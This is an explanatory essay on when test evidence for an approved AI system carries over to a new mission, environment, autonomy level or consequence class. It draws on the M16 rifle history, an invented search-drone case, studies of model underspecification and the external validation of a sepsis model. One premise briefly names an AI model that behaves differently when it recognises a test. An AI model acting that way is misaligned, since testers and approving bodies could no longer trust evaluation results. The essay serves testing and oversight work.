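# Transferring the Approval Evidence of AI Systems to New Missions, Environments and Autonomy Levels

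## Approval, intended use and test evidence

An approval, or authorisation, is a decision by a responsible body that people may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. The decision rests largely on tests, each done in a particular setting, on particular tasks, with particular people in charge. Owners of an approved system often want to use it in ways the tests did not cover. For example, a hospital buys image-reading software that the maker tested on another hospital's scanners, or a firm lets an AI agent send the messages it used to draft for a clerk. Transferring approval evidence means counting the old test results, wholly or in part, towards permission for the new use.

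Soldiers, doctors and engineers faced this problem long before AI. It is harder with systems that learn from examples, because their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is difficult to predict. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI in the US Department of the Air Force, AI models in the field are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and to behave in ways nobody anticipated.

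### The XM16E1 rifle

The XM16E1 was an early Army version of the M16, the rifle that American infantry carried in Vietnam. Remington loaded the first cartridges for it with IMR 4475, a powder that DuPont extruded into small tubes, and the Army and Air Force required that powder in their specification of 1962 and 1963. DuPont then said it could not meet the specification's limits on pressure and velocity. The Army needed 150 million rounds in fiscal year 1964 and had trouble finding a manufacturer for the first million. In the spring of 1964 it test-fired alternatives and approved WC 846, a ball powder (one with roughly spherical grains) from Olin Mathieson. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), the testers did not measure how fast the rifle cycled in automatic fire.

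Ball powder drove the rifle's mechanism harder, and both the rate of fire and the number of malfunctions rose. The specification capped the rate at 850 rounds a minute, but rifles approached 960 in the Army's trials of 1965 and 1966. Time's *Powder Pains*, a press report from the war years, put the new rate at 1,000.

The factory acceptance tests did not reveal this problem. The manufacturer, Colt, fired every rifle before delivery and fired 6,000 rounds through one rifle from each production lot. Colt's officials told the Army that more than half of the rifles would fail on rate of fire if the tests used both ball and extruded powder, and the Army let the company test with extruded powder alone. By September 1966, troops in Vietnam had fired about 99 million rounds, about 89 million of them with ball powder. A House subcommittee reported these facts in October 1967, and the U.S. Army panel,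 after reviewing more than 3,500 documents, agreed with it on both the acceptance tests and the powder used in the field. The factory results were accurate for extruded powder, which filled at most one in ten of the cartridges fired in Vietnam.

The panel accepted that ball powder was the main contributor to malfunctions by number, but it attributed the most serious malfunction, a spent case stuck in the chamber, to poor cleaning, worn extractors and corroded chambers. In the Army's own tests, however, that malfunction became rarer after the change of powder. The tests also differed from actual use in ways other than the powder. The Army ran about 250 tests of the M16, but only two in the tropics, the one environment where troops had used it in combat. It had first bought the rifle for airborne and special forces units, and in December 1965 approved it for ordinary infantry battalions in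 Vietnam. One brigade received its rifles ten days before deployment. The Army commands learned in June 1963 that the rifle needed a chamber brush, but nobody signed a contract for one until May 1966.

The reliability ranking of the two powders later reversed. From December 1966, Colt built rifles with a heavier buffer, the part that cushions the recoiling mechanism, and this lowered the rate of fire. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968), a study from the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, found that rifles with the new buffer were more reliable with ball powder than with extruded powder. A test in Panama in January 1968 had already linked one of the newer extruded powders to malfunctions, and the Department of Defense suspended its use in ordinary cartridges. The test results therefore applied to a particular combination of rifle,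 buffer and powder, and a change to any of these could overturn them.

Bruno and colleagues also compared the reliability figures that different kinds of evidence gave for the M16 of 1968:

| Where the figure comes from | Average rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|
| Factory function tests, every rifle | 1,922 |
| Factory endurance tests | 3,040 |
| Troop training | 2,293 |
| Test in Panama | 296 |
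| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 |

If the figures are taken at face value, the rifle was more than six times as reliable at the factory, and about forty times as reliable in the war, compared with Panama. The wartime figure assumes that soldiers reported every malfunction, which Bruno and colleagues thought questionable. The gap between the factory and Panama is harder to dismiss, and anyone who had seen only the factory tests would have had no reason to suspect it.

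### What an approval refers to

Who approves an AI system depends on the field. A weapons review board decides whether units may field a weapon and for what purpose. A medical regulator clears a device for a named condition and group of patients, and a vehicle authority may let driverless cars carry passengers only on certain roads. A company that releases an AI model often makes the decision itself and writes the permitted uses into its terms. Regulators also have rules on which later changes require an approval to be reviewed again.

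None of these bodies can sensibly approve a system for every use. A test estimates how often a system fails at some task in some conditions. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a failure does and who is there to catch it. Software that misses one tumour in fifty might be welcome as a second reader of scans but unacceptable as the only reader, even though its test results are the same. An approval therefore always refers to an intended use, which consists of the mission, environment, autonomy level and consequence class for which someone seeks permission. General-purpose AI models are hard to fit into this scheme because the same model can write software for one customer and answer medical questions for the next, so it has no single mission to test.

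The mission is the task the system is to accomplish, including what it acts on and what counts as success. A mission can change while its name stays the same. Soldiers in Vietnam fired the M16 on automatic about a third of the time, whereas most soldiers with the M14, the rifle it replaced, could fire only single shots. Automatic fire causes many more malfunctions, so comparing the rifles' field records partly means comparing two missions, although both count as "infantry rifle".

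The environment consists of the physical, digital and human conditions in which the system works, and how often each occurs. It includes the climate, the powder in the cartridge and the soldier's training. Vehicle engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. An intended environment that extends beyond this domain is a warning sign even before testing starts.

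How often each condition occurs matters as much as which conditions occur. These frequencies make up the operational profile, which the Army ignored in its rifle trials of 1965 and 1966. To get a single reliability figure, its analysts added up stoppages from 1,200 rounds in extreme heat, 3,000 rounds in extreme cold and 20 rounds in mud, among other tests, without weighting them by how often soldiers would meet each condition. By rounds fired, extreme cold counted 150 times as much as mud, although the rifle was going to Vietnam. Coverage is a cruder measure, the share of relevant conditions (or combinations of them) that the tests included at all. A programme with two tropical tests out of 250 covers the tropics but provides very little evidence of how the rifle will perform there.

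The autonomy level is how much the system decides or does without a person confirming or supervising it. The same detection software can mark a spot on a screen for someone to judge, or send a vehicle there without a person's confirmation. A test of the software with an attentive operator measures their combined performance, so a good result may be partly due to the operator.

The consequence class grades how severe the harm from a failure would be, and regulators and engineers use it to set how much evidence they require. For example, a rifle jam that delays a soldier by a minute on a training range may get him killed in an ambush, even though the rifle is the same. A higher consequence class therefore doesn't make the old test results any less true, but there may no longer be enough of them.

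Test results count as representative evidence when the test conditions match the intended use closely enough to estimate performance in it. Harsh conditions do not make a test representative. The U.S. Army panel wanted rifles tested under great but tolerable stress, for instance at the temperature where powder residue interfered most with the mechanism, because such tests expose faults that engineers can fix. But the panel said these tests are useless for estimating reliability in the field.

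### Kinds of test evidence

In developmental testing, the developers' engineers check components and then the whole system against a technical specification. In operational testing, typical users carry out realistic missions in realistic conditions, and testers assess whether the system gets the job done. The Panama trial was closer to operational testing than any test Colt ran at its plant.

Simulation replaces some or all of the real world with a computer model, which lets developers test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Its value depends on how closely the model matches what it replaces. Physical stand-ins have the same limitation. In 1963, Remington proof-tested its cartridges in a test barrel, unaware that the rifle's designer had altered the chamber of the production rifle. Cartridges made to suit the test barrel did not fit the rifle properly, and some blew their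 primers (the small caps that ignite the powder).

Service experience is the record of actual use after approval. It is the only evidence that by definition comes from the real environment, but the people who supply it have other work to do, so their reports may be incomplete. Marines in Vietnam reported fewer malfunctions of every kind than testers saw, except for stuck cartridge cases. The panel's explanation was that a man in combat is more likely to report a fault he cannot easily clear. Automatic logging can produce better records. The National Academies describe how some makers of self-driving cars save the data from moments when the software and the human driver disagree, and use it to improve the next version.

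For most of its history, the US Air Force finished developmental testing of an aircraft before it began operational testing. The National Academies think this sequence worked well for some 70 years but fails for AI. Developers have to keep retraining a model as conditions in the field shift, and each retrained version must be tested under both old and new conditions. Testing therefore has no natural end point at which an approval could become permanent.

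Congress created the independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. DOT&E produced the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the office's staff by more than half and that the number of programmes it oversees had fallen from 251 to 152. The office no longer oversees operational testing of the XM7, the Army's new rifle.

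DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* describes a plan to use data from a programme's whole life, including contractors' tests, developmental tests, maintenance and the first operational use of early versions. This seems sensible, since operational tests are expensive and good data should not be wasted. But the M16 figures suggest that pooled data can support an approval only if each result is kept with a record of the conditions behind it, including the version of the system and the people who operated it. An average of the M16's factory, Panama and Southeast Asia results would not describe how the rifle performed in any of those settings.

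### An invented example: the search drone

The following case and its figures are invented. A rescue authority has approved a drone to search woodland for missing people by day. The drone flies a search pattern, and its software marks anything in the camera image that looks like a person. A trained operator checks each mark and confirms or rejects it before anyone on the ground responds to it. Meanwhile, teams on foot search the same area.

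The approval rested on developmental tests, operational tests and simulation, and service experience has been added since. The developer tested the software on aerial photographs that it had kept out of the training data. Rescue volunteers then flew 200 staged searches for people hiding in the woods and found 184 of them. Simulated flights checked the search pattern and the battery reserve. After the approval, rescue services flew 40 real searches over one summer, and the drone is not known to have missed anyone.

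Four organisations now want to use it in new ways. A mountain rescue service proposes to fly it in winter over snow and rock, which changes the environment but not the task or the confirmation by an operator. A border police force wants to use it to spot vehicles. This changes the mission, because the software must recognise a different kind of object and the people the police are looking for may be trying to hide.

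A county rescue service would still use the drone to search for people in woodland in daylight, but wants it to redirect ground teams without waiting for confirmation, which would raise its autonomy level. A false detection took a few seconds of the operator's time in the tests, but in the new use it would pull a team away from where the missing person might be.

A ski resort wants the drone to be the only means of searching for avalanche victims. In woodland, a team on foot might still find a person the drone missed, but on the avalanche slope no one searches after the drone, so the consequence class goes up. The resort's plan also introduces snow and victims who may be partly buried. Real proposals often change several parts of the intended use at once, while their descriptions mention only one.

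All four proposals use the same drone, and each applicant can give the authority the same woodland test results. Any inference from those results to a new use depends on six premises, and the proposals cast doubt on different ones. Which of the old results count for each change, and what new tests must the applicants run?

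## The argument from a tested use to a new use

Anyone who offers old test results in support of a new use is making an argument, most of which usually stays unwritten. The county rescue service, for instance, might write only that the drone found 184 of 200 people in the staged searches, so it should find about as many when it directs the ground teams itself. To get from the searches to that forecast, the service has to assume six things:

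1. The system in use is the system that the testers tested. If it isn't, the results describe a different system, perhaps an earlier version or a sibling trained by the same method.
2. The tests covered the conditions of the new use in known proportions. If they didn't, the overall failure rate is an average over the wrong mix of conditions, and for any condition the testers never met there is no result to average.
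3. The tests measured success at the new task. If they measured success at something else, the score may be correct and irrelevant.
4. People played the same part in the tests as they will in use. If an operator caught errors during the tests and nobody will catch them afterwards, the tests understate the harm those errors do.
5. The record is long enough for the failure rate that the new use tolerates. If it is too short, the results fit an acceptable system and an unacceptable one equally well.
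6. The system and any opponent behave in use as they did in the tests. If an opponent adapts, or an AI model acts differently when it recognises a test, past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones.

If a premise is false, the system may still do well, but the applicant has lost one reason to expect this and needs another, usually from a new test. The four drone proposals have different weaknesses. The mountain rescue service needs evidence about snow and the border police need evidence about vehicles, but the tests included neither. The border police's targets may also learn to evade the drone. The county would remove the operator, who was part of the tests. The ski resort may tolerate far fewer misses than the 16 that the volunteers recorded, and 40 real searches are too few to show that the drone does better than that. All four applicants assume that their drone will be the same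 as the one tested.

People commonly leave such premises unstated. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST found that people who evaluate AI models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) often rely on implicit assumptions and mix up different measures of performance.

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, Bieber and colleagues (2020) warn that over-optimising a system for one task can raise its score there but make it perform worse when transferred to a related task. They therefore want testers to measure flexibility as well as performance. They also point out that even a fully autonomous system has a person somewhere in its chain of decisions, if only to give the first order. For systems that face opponents, they would measure how quickly each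 side adapts to the other, because a system that passes against a fixed list of attacks may fail against later ones.

### The same system

For a system that learns from examples, the premise that the system is unchanged holds only if the new user receives the same trained model, down to its numerical settings. Delivery of the same machine does not guarantee this. Training a neural network usually involves chance, for instance in the random numbers from which it starts, so developers who repeat the training get a different network each time. They commonly treat such networks as interchangeable if they score equally well on held-out examples, which are of the same kind as the training data but were not used to train the network.

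D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, checked whether they really are interchangeable. They trained 50 image-recognition networks of one design, ResNet-50, on one collection of labelled photographs, ImageNet. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. D'Amour and colleagues then compared the networks on the standard test photographs and on distorted copies of them:

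| Test photographs | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks scored nearly the same on the standard photographs, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones, and a network's standard score did not reliably predict its rank on those. The effect also appeared in a larger, more accurate kind of network that was first trained on far more images. Thirty networks of this kind averaged 86.2% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

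D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. The training data don't determine which of several patterns a network should rely on, so the pattern it uses depends on chance. A misleading clue in the data, such as the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious skin lesions, is a different and better-known problem. It should harm every model the procedure produces in much the same way.

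D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system meant for real clinics, which grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these than on the 3,712 standard test photographs, and sample size alone does not easily explain the gap (p = 0.007). The stated confidence of two copies was about equally trustworthy on the four familiar camera types, but its trustworthiness differed markedly between them on the fifth. The evidence from a system for skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

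These results mean that a retrained model is not the tested system, even if the developer used the same data and method and the model matches the old score. Even if the model is untouched, its score in familiar conditions does not show how that particular copy will behave in unfamiliar ones. However, the distortions were the most severe in the benchmark, and pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. An authority that tested any one of the 50 networks on pixelated photographs would have rejected it, but the standard score would not have shown either the large common loss or the smaller differences between copies.

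### Reweighting results for a new mix of conditions

Suppose, then, that the drone is exactly the one the testers flew and only the conditions differ. The failure rate in use is a weighted sum over those conditions:

failure rate in use = Σ (frequency of the condition in use) × (failure rate in that condition)

To continue with invented figures, suppose that the drone sometimes breaks off a search and lands by itself, and that the developer counted these failures separately over 1,000 test flights. In clear air it happened once in 950 flights, or about 0.1%. In fog it happened twice in 50 flights, or 4%. The overall rate depends on where the next owner flies:

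| Conditions in use | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% clear, 5% fog (as in the tests) | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% | about 0.3% |
| 50% clear, 50% fog | 0.50 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 4% | 2.05% |
| 45% clear, 45% fog, 10% snow | 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.10 × unknown | between 1.8% and 11.8% |

A coastal service that flies in fog half the time would see about seven times as many failures as the tests suggest, even with the same drone. It can calculate this before buying if the developer reported results for clear air and fog separately. But the developer never flew in snow, so the failure rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. If snow flights make up 10% of use, they could add as much as 10 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Reweighting the test results cannot lower that limit because none of them come from snow. An engineer may have good reasons to expect the drone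 to manage in snow, but they would have to come from something other than these flights.

Even the table's failure rate for fog is uncertain. It comes from two failures in 50 flights, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 13.7%. If the clear-air rate is held at 0.1%, the coastal service's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 6.9%. For the original owner, who meets fog on one flight in twenty, the range is only about 0.1% to 0.8%. A condition that was minor in the old use can dominate the new one, and the testers probably ran few trials of it because it was minor.

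Test results are representative of a use, to within a chosen margin, if the failure rate calculated from them with the formula is within that margin of the true rate in use. This requires an applicant to know how often each condition will occur and to have enough trials in every condition that matters. The failure rate within each condition must also be the same in testing and in use. The proportions of the tests don't have to match those of the use. Testers often do well to fly more in fog than users will, because that is where the failures are, and correct the proportions afterwards. They can't make this correction if they keep only a pooled total, like the Army's figure for the M16.

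How finely to divide the conditions is less obvious. "Fog" might mean a thin haze in one valley and a visibility of 20 metres in the next, in which case the 4% doesn't carry over. Splitting fog by density would help, but each split leaves fewer flights per category. Five factors with two values each already make 32 combinations, with about 31 of the developer's flights in each if the flights were spread evenly.

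### Which differences a calculation can correct

Reweighting works only if fog in the new place is as hard for the drone as fog in the old one. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when such an assumption permits a transfer. Their paper *External Validity* (2015) defines transportability as a licence to apply causal effects learned in experiments to a new population in which researchers can only observe. For the drone, the experiments are the test flights, and the observations might be weather records and maps of the new area, which the applicant can collect without flying there.

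The analysis starts from a drawing that Pearl and Bareinboim call a selection diagram. People who know the subject draw an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences and mark every point at which the two settings might differ. They then use the do-calculus, a set of algebraic rules for cause and effect, to check whether they can express the result they want without new experiments. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines an effect as transportable if, in every model that fits the diagram, researchers can compute a unique value for it from observations and experiments in the old setting and observations in the new one.

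Three of the paper's examples concern human populations but have close equivalents for the drone. In one, two populations have different age distributions. Similarly, two regions can differ in how often they have fog, and the weighted sum above corrects for this by using the new region's fog frequencies.

In another example, the age distributions are equal, but the relation between age and a recorded proxy for it differs. Similarly, two weather stations might record the same haze as "fog" and "mist". An applicant who reweights by those labels will introduce an error into a result that needed no correction. A difference in the data does not always justify a correction, so somebody has to find out whether the air differs or only the label.

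In the remaining example, the populations differ in how an intermediate quantity responds to the treatment. Suppose the operator chooses the flying height, which determines how much of the ground the camera can see. In a denser forest, the same height gives a poorer view. If the forest affects failures only through the view, the applicant can keep the old failure rates for each quality of view and combine them with new measurements of the view at each height.

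Such a calculation can't account for some differences. If mountain fog freezes on the rotors and valley fog doesn't, the failure rate in fog differs between the two places, and the size of the difference can't be calculated from weather records. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) includes a graphical test for whether a causal diagram permits a transfer. If it doesn't, the applicant has to fly in mountain fog or get data from someone who has.

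The theory shows exactly what follows from a diagram, but the diagram itself is an assumption. Leaving out a mark assumes that the two settings do not differ at that point, and the old tests can't confirm this. The assumption is especially hard to defend for learned systems, because nobody can confidently list the features of an image to which a network responds. Porter and colleagues likewise conclude that testers who can't see how a system makes decisions can't infer what it will do in scenarios they haven't tried.

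The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that properties such as unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input and a complicated dependence on the training data undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests. A selection diagram doesn't remove this difficulty, but an approving body could still ask for one, because it forces the applicant to commit to a list of what is assumed to stay the same in the new use.

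### Measuring coverage

Authorities can quantify how closely the tests match the use by measuring either coverage or representativeness. Representativeness compares how often each condition appeared in the tests with how often it will occur in use.

*SCOUT* (2025), a paper on driving data, defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody can write down all possible hazards, so in practice people measure coverage against a limited list. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, collected more than 200,000 driving scenarios in ten categories from one set of traffic recordings and showed that coverage can reach 100% under certain conditions. They leave measuring the completeness of the data and the scenarios to future research. A figure of 100% therefore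 means that the data include everything on the list, but the list may omit whatever causes an accident.

Covering each condition singly is a weak requirement, since failures can arise from combinations. Combinatorial coverage deals with this by counting combinations of a chosen number of factors, *t*:

coverage = (number of *t*-way combinations in the tests) ÷ (number of valid *t*-way combinations)

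Suppose the drone's flights vary by three factors: clear or foggy air, bright light or dusk, and broadleaved or conifer forest. One flight in clear air and bright light over broadleaved trees and another in fog at dusk over conifers cover all six values, or 100%. But the two flights include only six of the twelve possible pairs of values from different factors, so two-way coverage is 50%. Neither flight tests fog in bright light, for example.

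For a new use, the total number of possible combinations matters less than the number that will occur in use and did not occur in the tests. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a combinatorial measure for comparing two data sets in this way. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) contains the formula for what the field calls set difference combinatorial coverage:

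set difference = (number of combinations in the new data but not in the old) ÷ (number of combinations in the new data)

A value of 0 means that the old data contain every combination found in the new data, and a value of 1 means that they contain none of them. Swapping the two data sets can change the value, because a varied set may contain nearly every combination in a narrow one, while the narrow set lacks many of those in the varied one.

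This asymmetry explained a puzzling result in aircraft detection. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes software that had learned to detect planes in images of Southern California and performed significantly worse when given a mission in Northern California. A presentation at an AI workshop of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also covered the reverse transfer. Software trained on the north performed no worse in the south, although it had learned from 10,849 images and the southern version from 21,151. The presenter remarked that this seems backwards, because more data should help.

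The researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges. The northern images contained 98% of the combinations found in the southern ones, whereas the southern images contained only 88% of those found in the northern ones. The set difference was therefore 0.02 for the move south, which did not reduce performance, and 0.12 for the move north, which did. An authority could have calculated both figures from unlabelled images before the transfer. However, the measure predicted only which move would reduce performance, not by how much. The test also covered only one kind of object in two parts of one state, and another choice of features might have given different figures.

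Coverage also doesn't measure how often each combination occurs, which can matter during training as well as testing. A pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, found that skewed data may raise or lower performance. Rankings of feature importance didn't predict the effect, and adding more data didn't necessarily remove it. There seems to be no simple way to infer a system's failure rate from the make-up of its training data.

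### Measuring representativeness

The most developed recent attempt to measure representativeness comes from vehicle engineering. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish a vehicle's operational design domain from its target operational domain, the real conditions it may meet. They divide those conditions into categories such as "clear, urban, night, heavy traffic, over 50 km/h". Their main measure is the total variation distance between the mix in the test suite and the mix on the road:

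distance = ½ Σ | share of the category in the tests − share of the category in use |

The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no category in common. Nobody knows the mix on the road exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate it from a limited sample of real driving together with prior beliefs. They vary the strength of those beliefs and report a range of distances. They also model the links between factors, such as the effect of road type on speed. If testers treated the factors as independent, they would misjudge how often combinations of them occur.

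The overall failure rate can change between two mixes by at most the distance between them multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest category failure rates. The drone's 95/5 and 50/50 mixes are 0.45 apart, and its failure rates in fog and clear air differ by 3.9 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 1.755 points, exactly the rise from 0.295% to 2.05%. If the gap is unknown because some category has no results, the cautious assumption is a gap of 100 points. A distance of only 0.005 then still allows a rise of half a point, which is more than the drone's overall failure rate in the tests. Whether a small distance is reassuring therefore depends on how low the tolerable failure rate is.

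Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a numerical example that should not reassure anyone about a real test suite, and they present it only as a simplified illustration. They generated 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories, deliberately including extra bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions, and reported distances between 0.001 and 0.005 from the estimated road conditions. These distances are surprisingly small for a suite designed to differ from the road. The counts from the test suite seem to have also served as the sample of real driving. The reported distances shrink almost in proportion to the weight of the prior beliefs, from 0.0045 to 0.0011 as the weight falls from 20 to 5, and would fall to zero if the weight did, as happens when a data set is compared with itself. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that test suites and estimates of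 road conditions often come from the same limited data.

The method is also limited for new environments because Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the mixes only where the target conditions fall inside the operational design domain. For the mountain rescue service, this would exclude snow from the calculation, and the woodland tests might then look representative of the remaining conditions. An applicant would therefore have to report the share of target conditions excluded alongside the distance.

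### The Pentagon's procedure

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational tests of AI makes parts of this reasoning mandatory. It distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers train a model on the training set, adjust it with the validation set and measure the finished model on a test set that they share with the government's testers. The testers must also have an independent test set that shares no examples with the other three and that the developers never see. The operational test agency withholds this set with the help of a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints. This protects the result from developers who adjust the model, perhaps unintentionally, until it passes a familiar test.

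The independent set has to be operationally representative, but it should also contain examples unlike the training data, to show how the system handles changing conditions. Adding unusual examples can conflict with the first requirement, because the set no longer has the proportions of ordinary use and its average score no longer estimates performance in that use. Testers can meet both requirements if they record the condition of every example and reweight the scores to match ordinary use, a step that the manual's section on test data does not state explicitly.

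The test agencies must also define in advance what would make a test adequate. The manual's two example measures are how far the test data differ from the training data and whether the test data contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. The second is close to the combinatorial coverage of Lanus and colleagues. The manual sets no thresholds, so each programme has to choose and defend its own.

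The manual also covers several other premises. To address whether the system is still the same, test plans must state when and how often developers retrain a model. Testers must consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and what happens when engineers compress a model to fit other hardware. They also examine whether users can predict the system's actions and recognise unexpected ones in time, and they include opponents' attempts to poison the data or deceive the model. The manual gives less guidance on the length of the record. The independent set should grow until it reflects the operational space "with statistical significance", but the manual does not specify how small a failure rate the tests must be able to detect.

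All this applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The Department of Defense excluded reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and generative AI from the manual until test procedures for them mature. Its 2025 guidebook on developmental tests likewise leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The department now calls itself the Department of War. In July 2026 its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual of 9 December 2024 with no change recorded, so the exclusion remained in place. The manual therefore has no procedure for deciding which old results still count when a military office moves a language-model agent from one task to another.

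ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* describes the department's call to industry, open until 24 March 2026, for software and benchmarks that the government could use to test new AI models against particular missions. Vendors were to break each mission into measurable tasks, make the benchmarks hard to game and support tests of agents. The government also wants to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Such benchmarks would address the task and the human role directly, but turning the scores into a failure rate in use would also require knowing how often each kind of task comes up in the mission.

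## Moving an approved system to a new environment

Moving an approved system to a new environment usually leaves its task and the human role unchanged. The main uncertainty is whether the tests covered the new conditions in known proportions. Engineers try to resolve this with a written list of permitted conditions. The list is necessary, but it doesn't record how often each condition occurs, so a system can have very different failure rates in two places that both satisfy it.

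### What a list of permitted conditions leaves out

SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, defines the operational design domain as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, such as certain roads, regions and times of day. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) finds this definition ambiguous because the standard never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and restates it in terms of sets.

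Shakeri starts with attributes, for instance road type, and the values each can take. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of those values. The operational design domain is the subset in which engineers designed a particular system to work safely, and a specification picks out that subset with statements that are either true or false. One example permits a car to drive only if all three of these hold:

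- the road is a motorway
- no pedestrians are present
- the speed is at most 60 km/h

The car can check the statements continuously as it drives if its sensors measure the attributes. Without a smoke detector, for example, it can't check whether it has entered smoke.

A specification may also omit an attribute. Shakeri's basic assumption is that the system may then operate at any value of that attribute. ASAM OpenODD, an industry standard for writing machine-readable specifications, lets the writer choose between a permissive mode, which allows whatever the specification omits, and a restrictive mode, which excludes it (*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, 2025). If the approval for the mountain rescue service's drone lists limits on wind and daylight but doesn't mention ground cover, a permissive reading could let the service fly over snow even though nobody has tested the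 drone there.

Nobody can be sure that the definition of an operational design domain lists the right attributes. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers and knew of no method for defining a domain completely. After an accident, it may therefore be unclear whether the system failed inside its domain or had already left it.

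Even a perfect list of the conditions in a system's operational design domain would not include how often each one occurs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driverless car's domain includes roadworks, and that the car fails on one in 100 trips through them but only one in 10,000 other trips. If roadworks affect 1% of trips in one city and 10% in another, the car would fail on about 2 trips in 10,000 in the first city and about 11 in 10,000 in the second, while staying within its domain in both.

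FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that follows ISO 34503, notes that the target operational domain (the conditions at the destination) may include conditions outside the operational design domain. An applicant should therefore identify those conditions and either run new tests for them or exclude them. For target conditions inside the design domain, the applicant must find out how often they occur at the destination compared with the tests.

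*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report from a German software company, proposes writing the frequencies into the specification. In its example, two careful testers measure the same software's accuracy as 94% and 86% because one used mostly photographs of cats and the other mostly photographs of dogs. At Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

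Under this proposal, engineers state how common each value is on its own and how the values depend on each other, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination occurs. Engineers should keep dividing the conditions into categories until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a category. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, but reports that in earlier experiments even a rough model of the frequencies worked significantly better than choosing combinations evenly.

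A list of operating conditions also doesn't fully describe the data that reach the system. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes a domain described by weather, roads and traffic from the distribution of pixels that the cameras produce. Two places could have the same listed conditions, occurring equally often, and still supply different data because their cameras differ. Hospitals have had this problem repeatedly and have measured its consequences better than most other users of AI.

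### A sepsis model in other hospitals

In medicine, an external validation tests a finished model on patients from outside the places where its developers got their data. One much-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

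*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 7% of them. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

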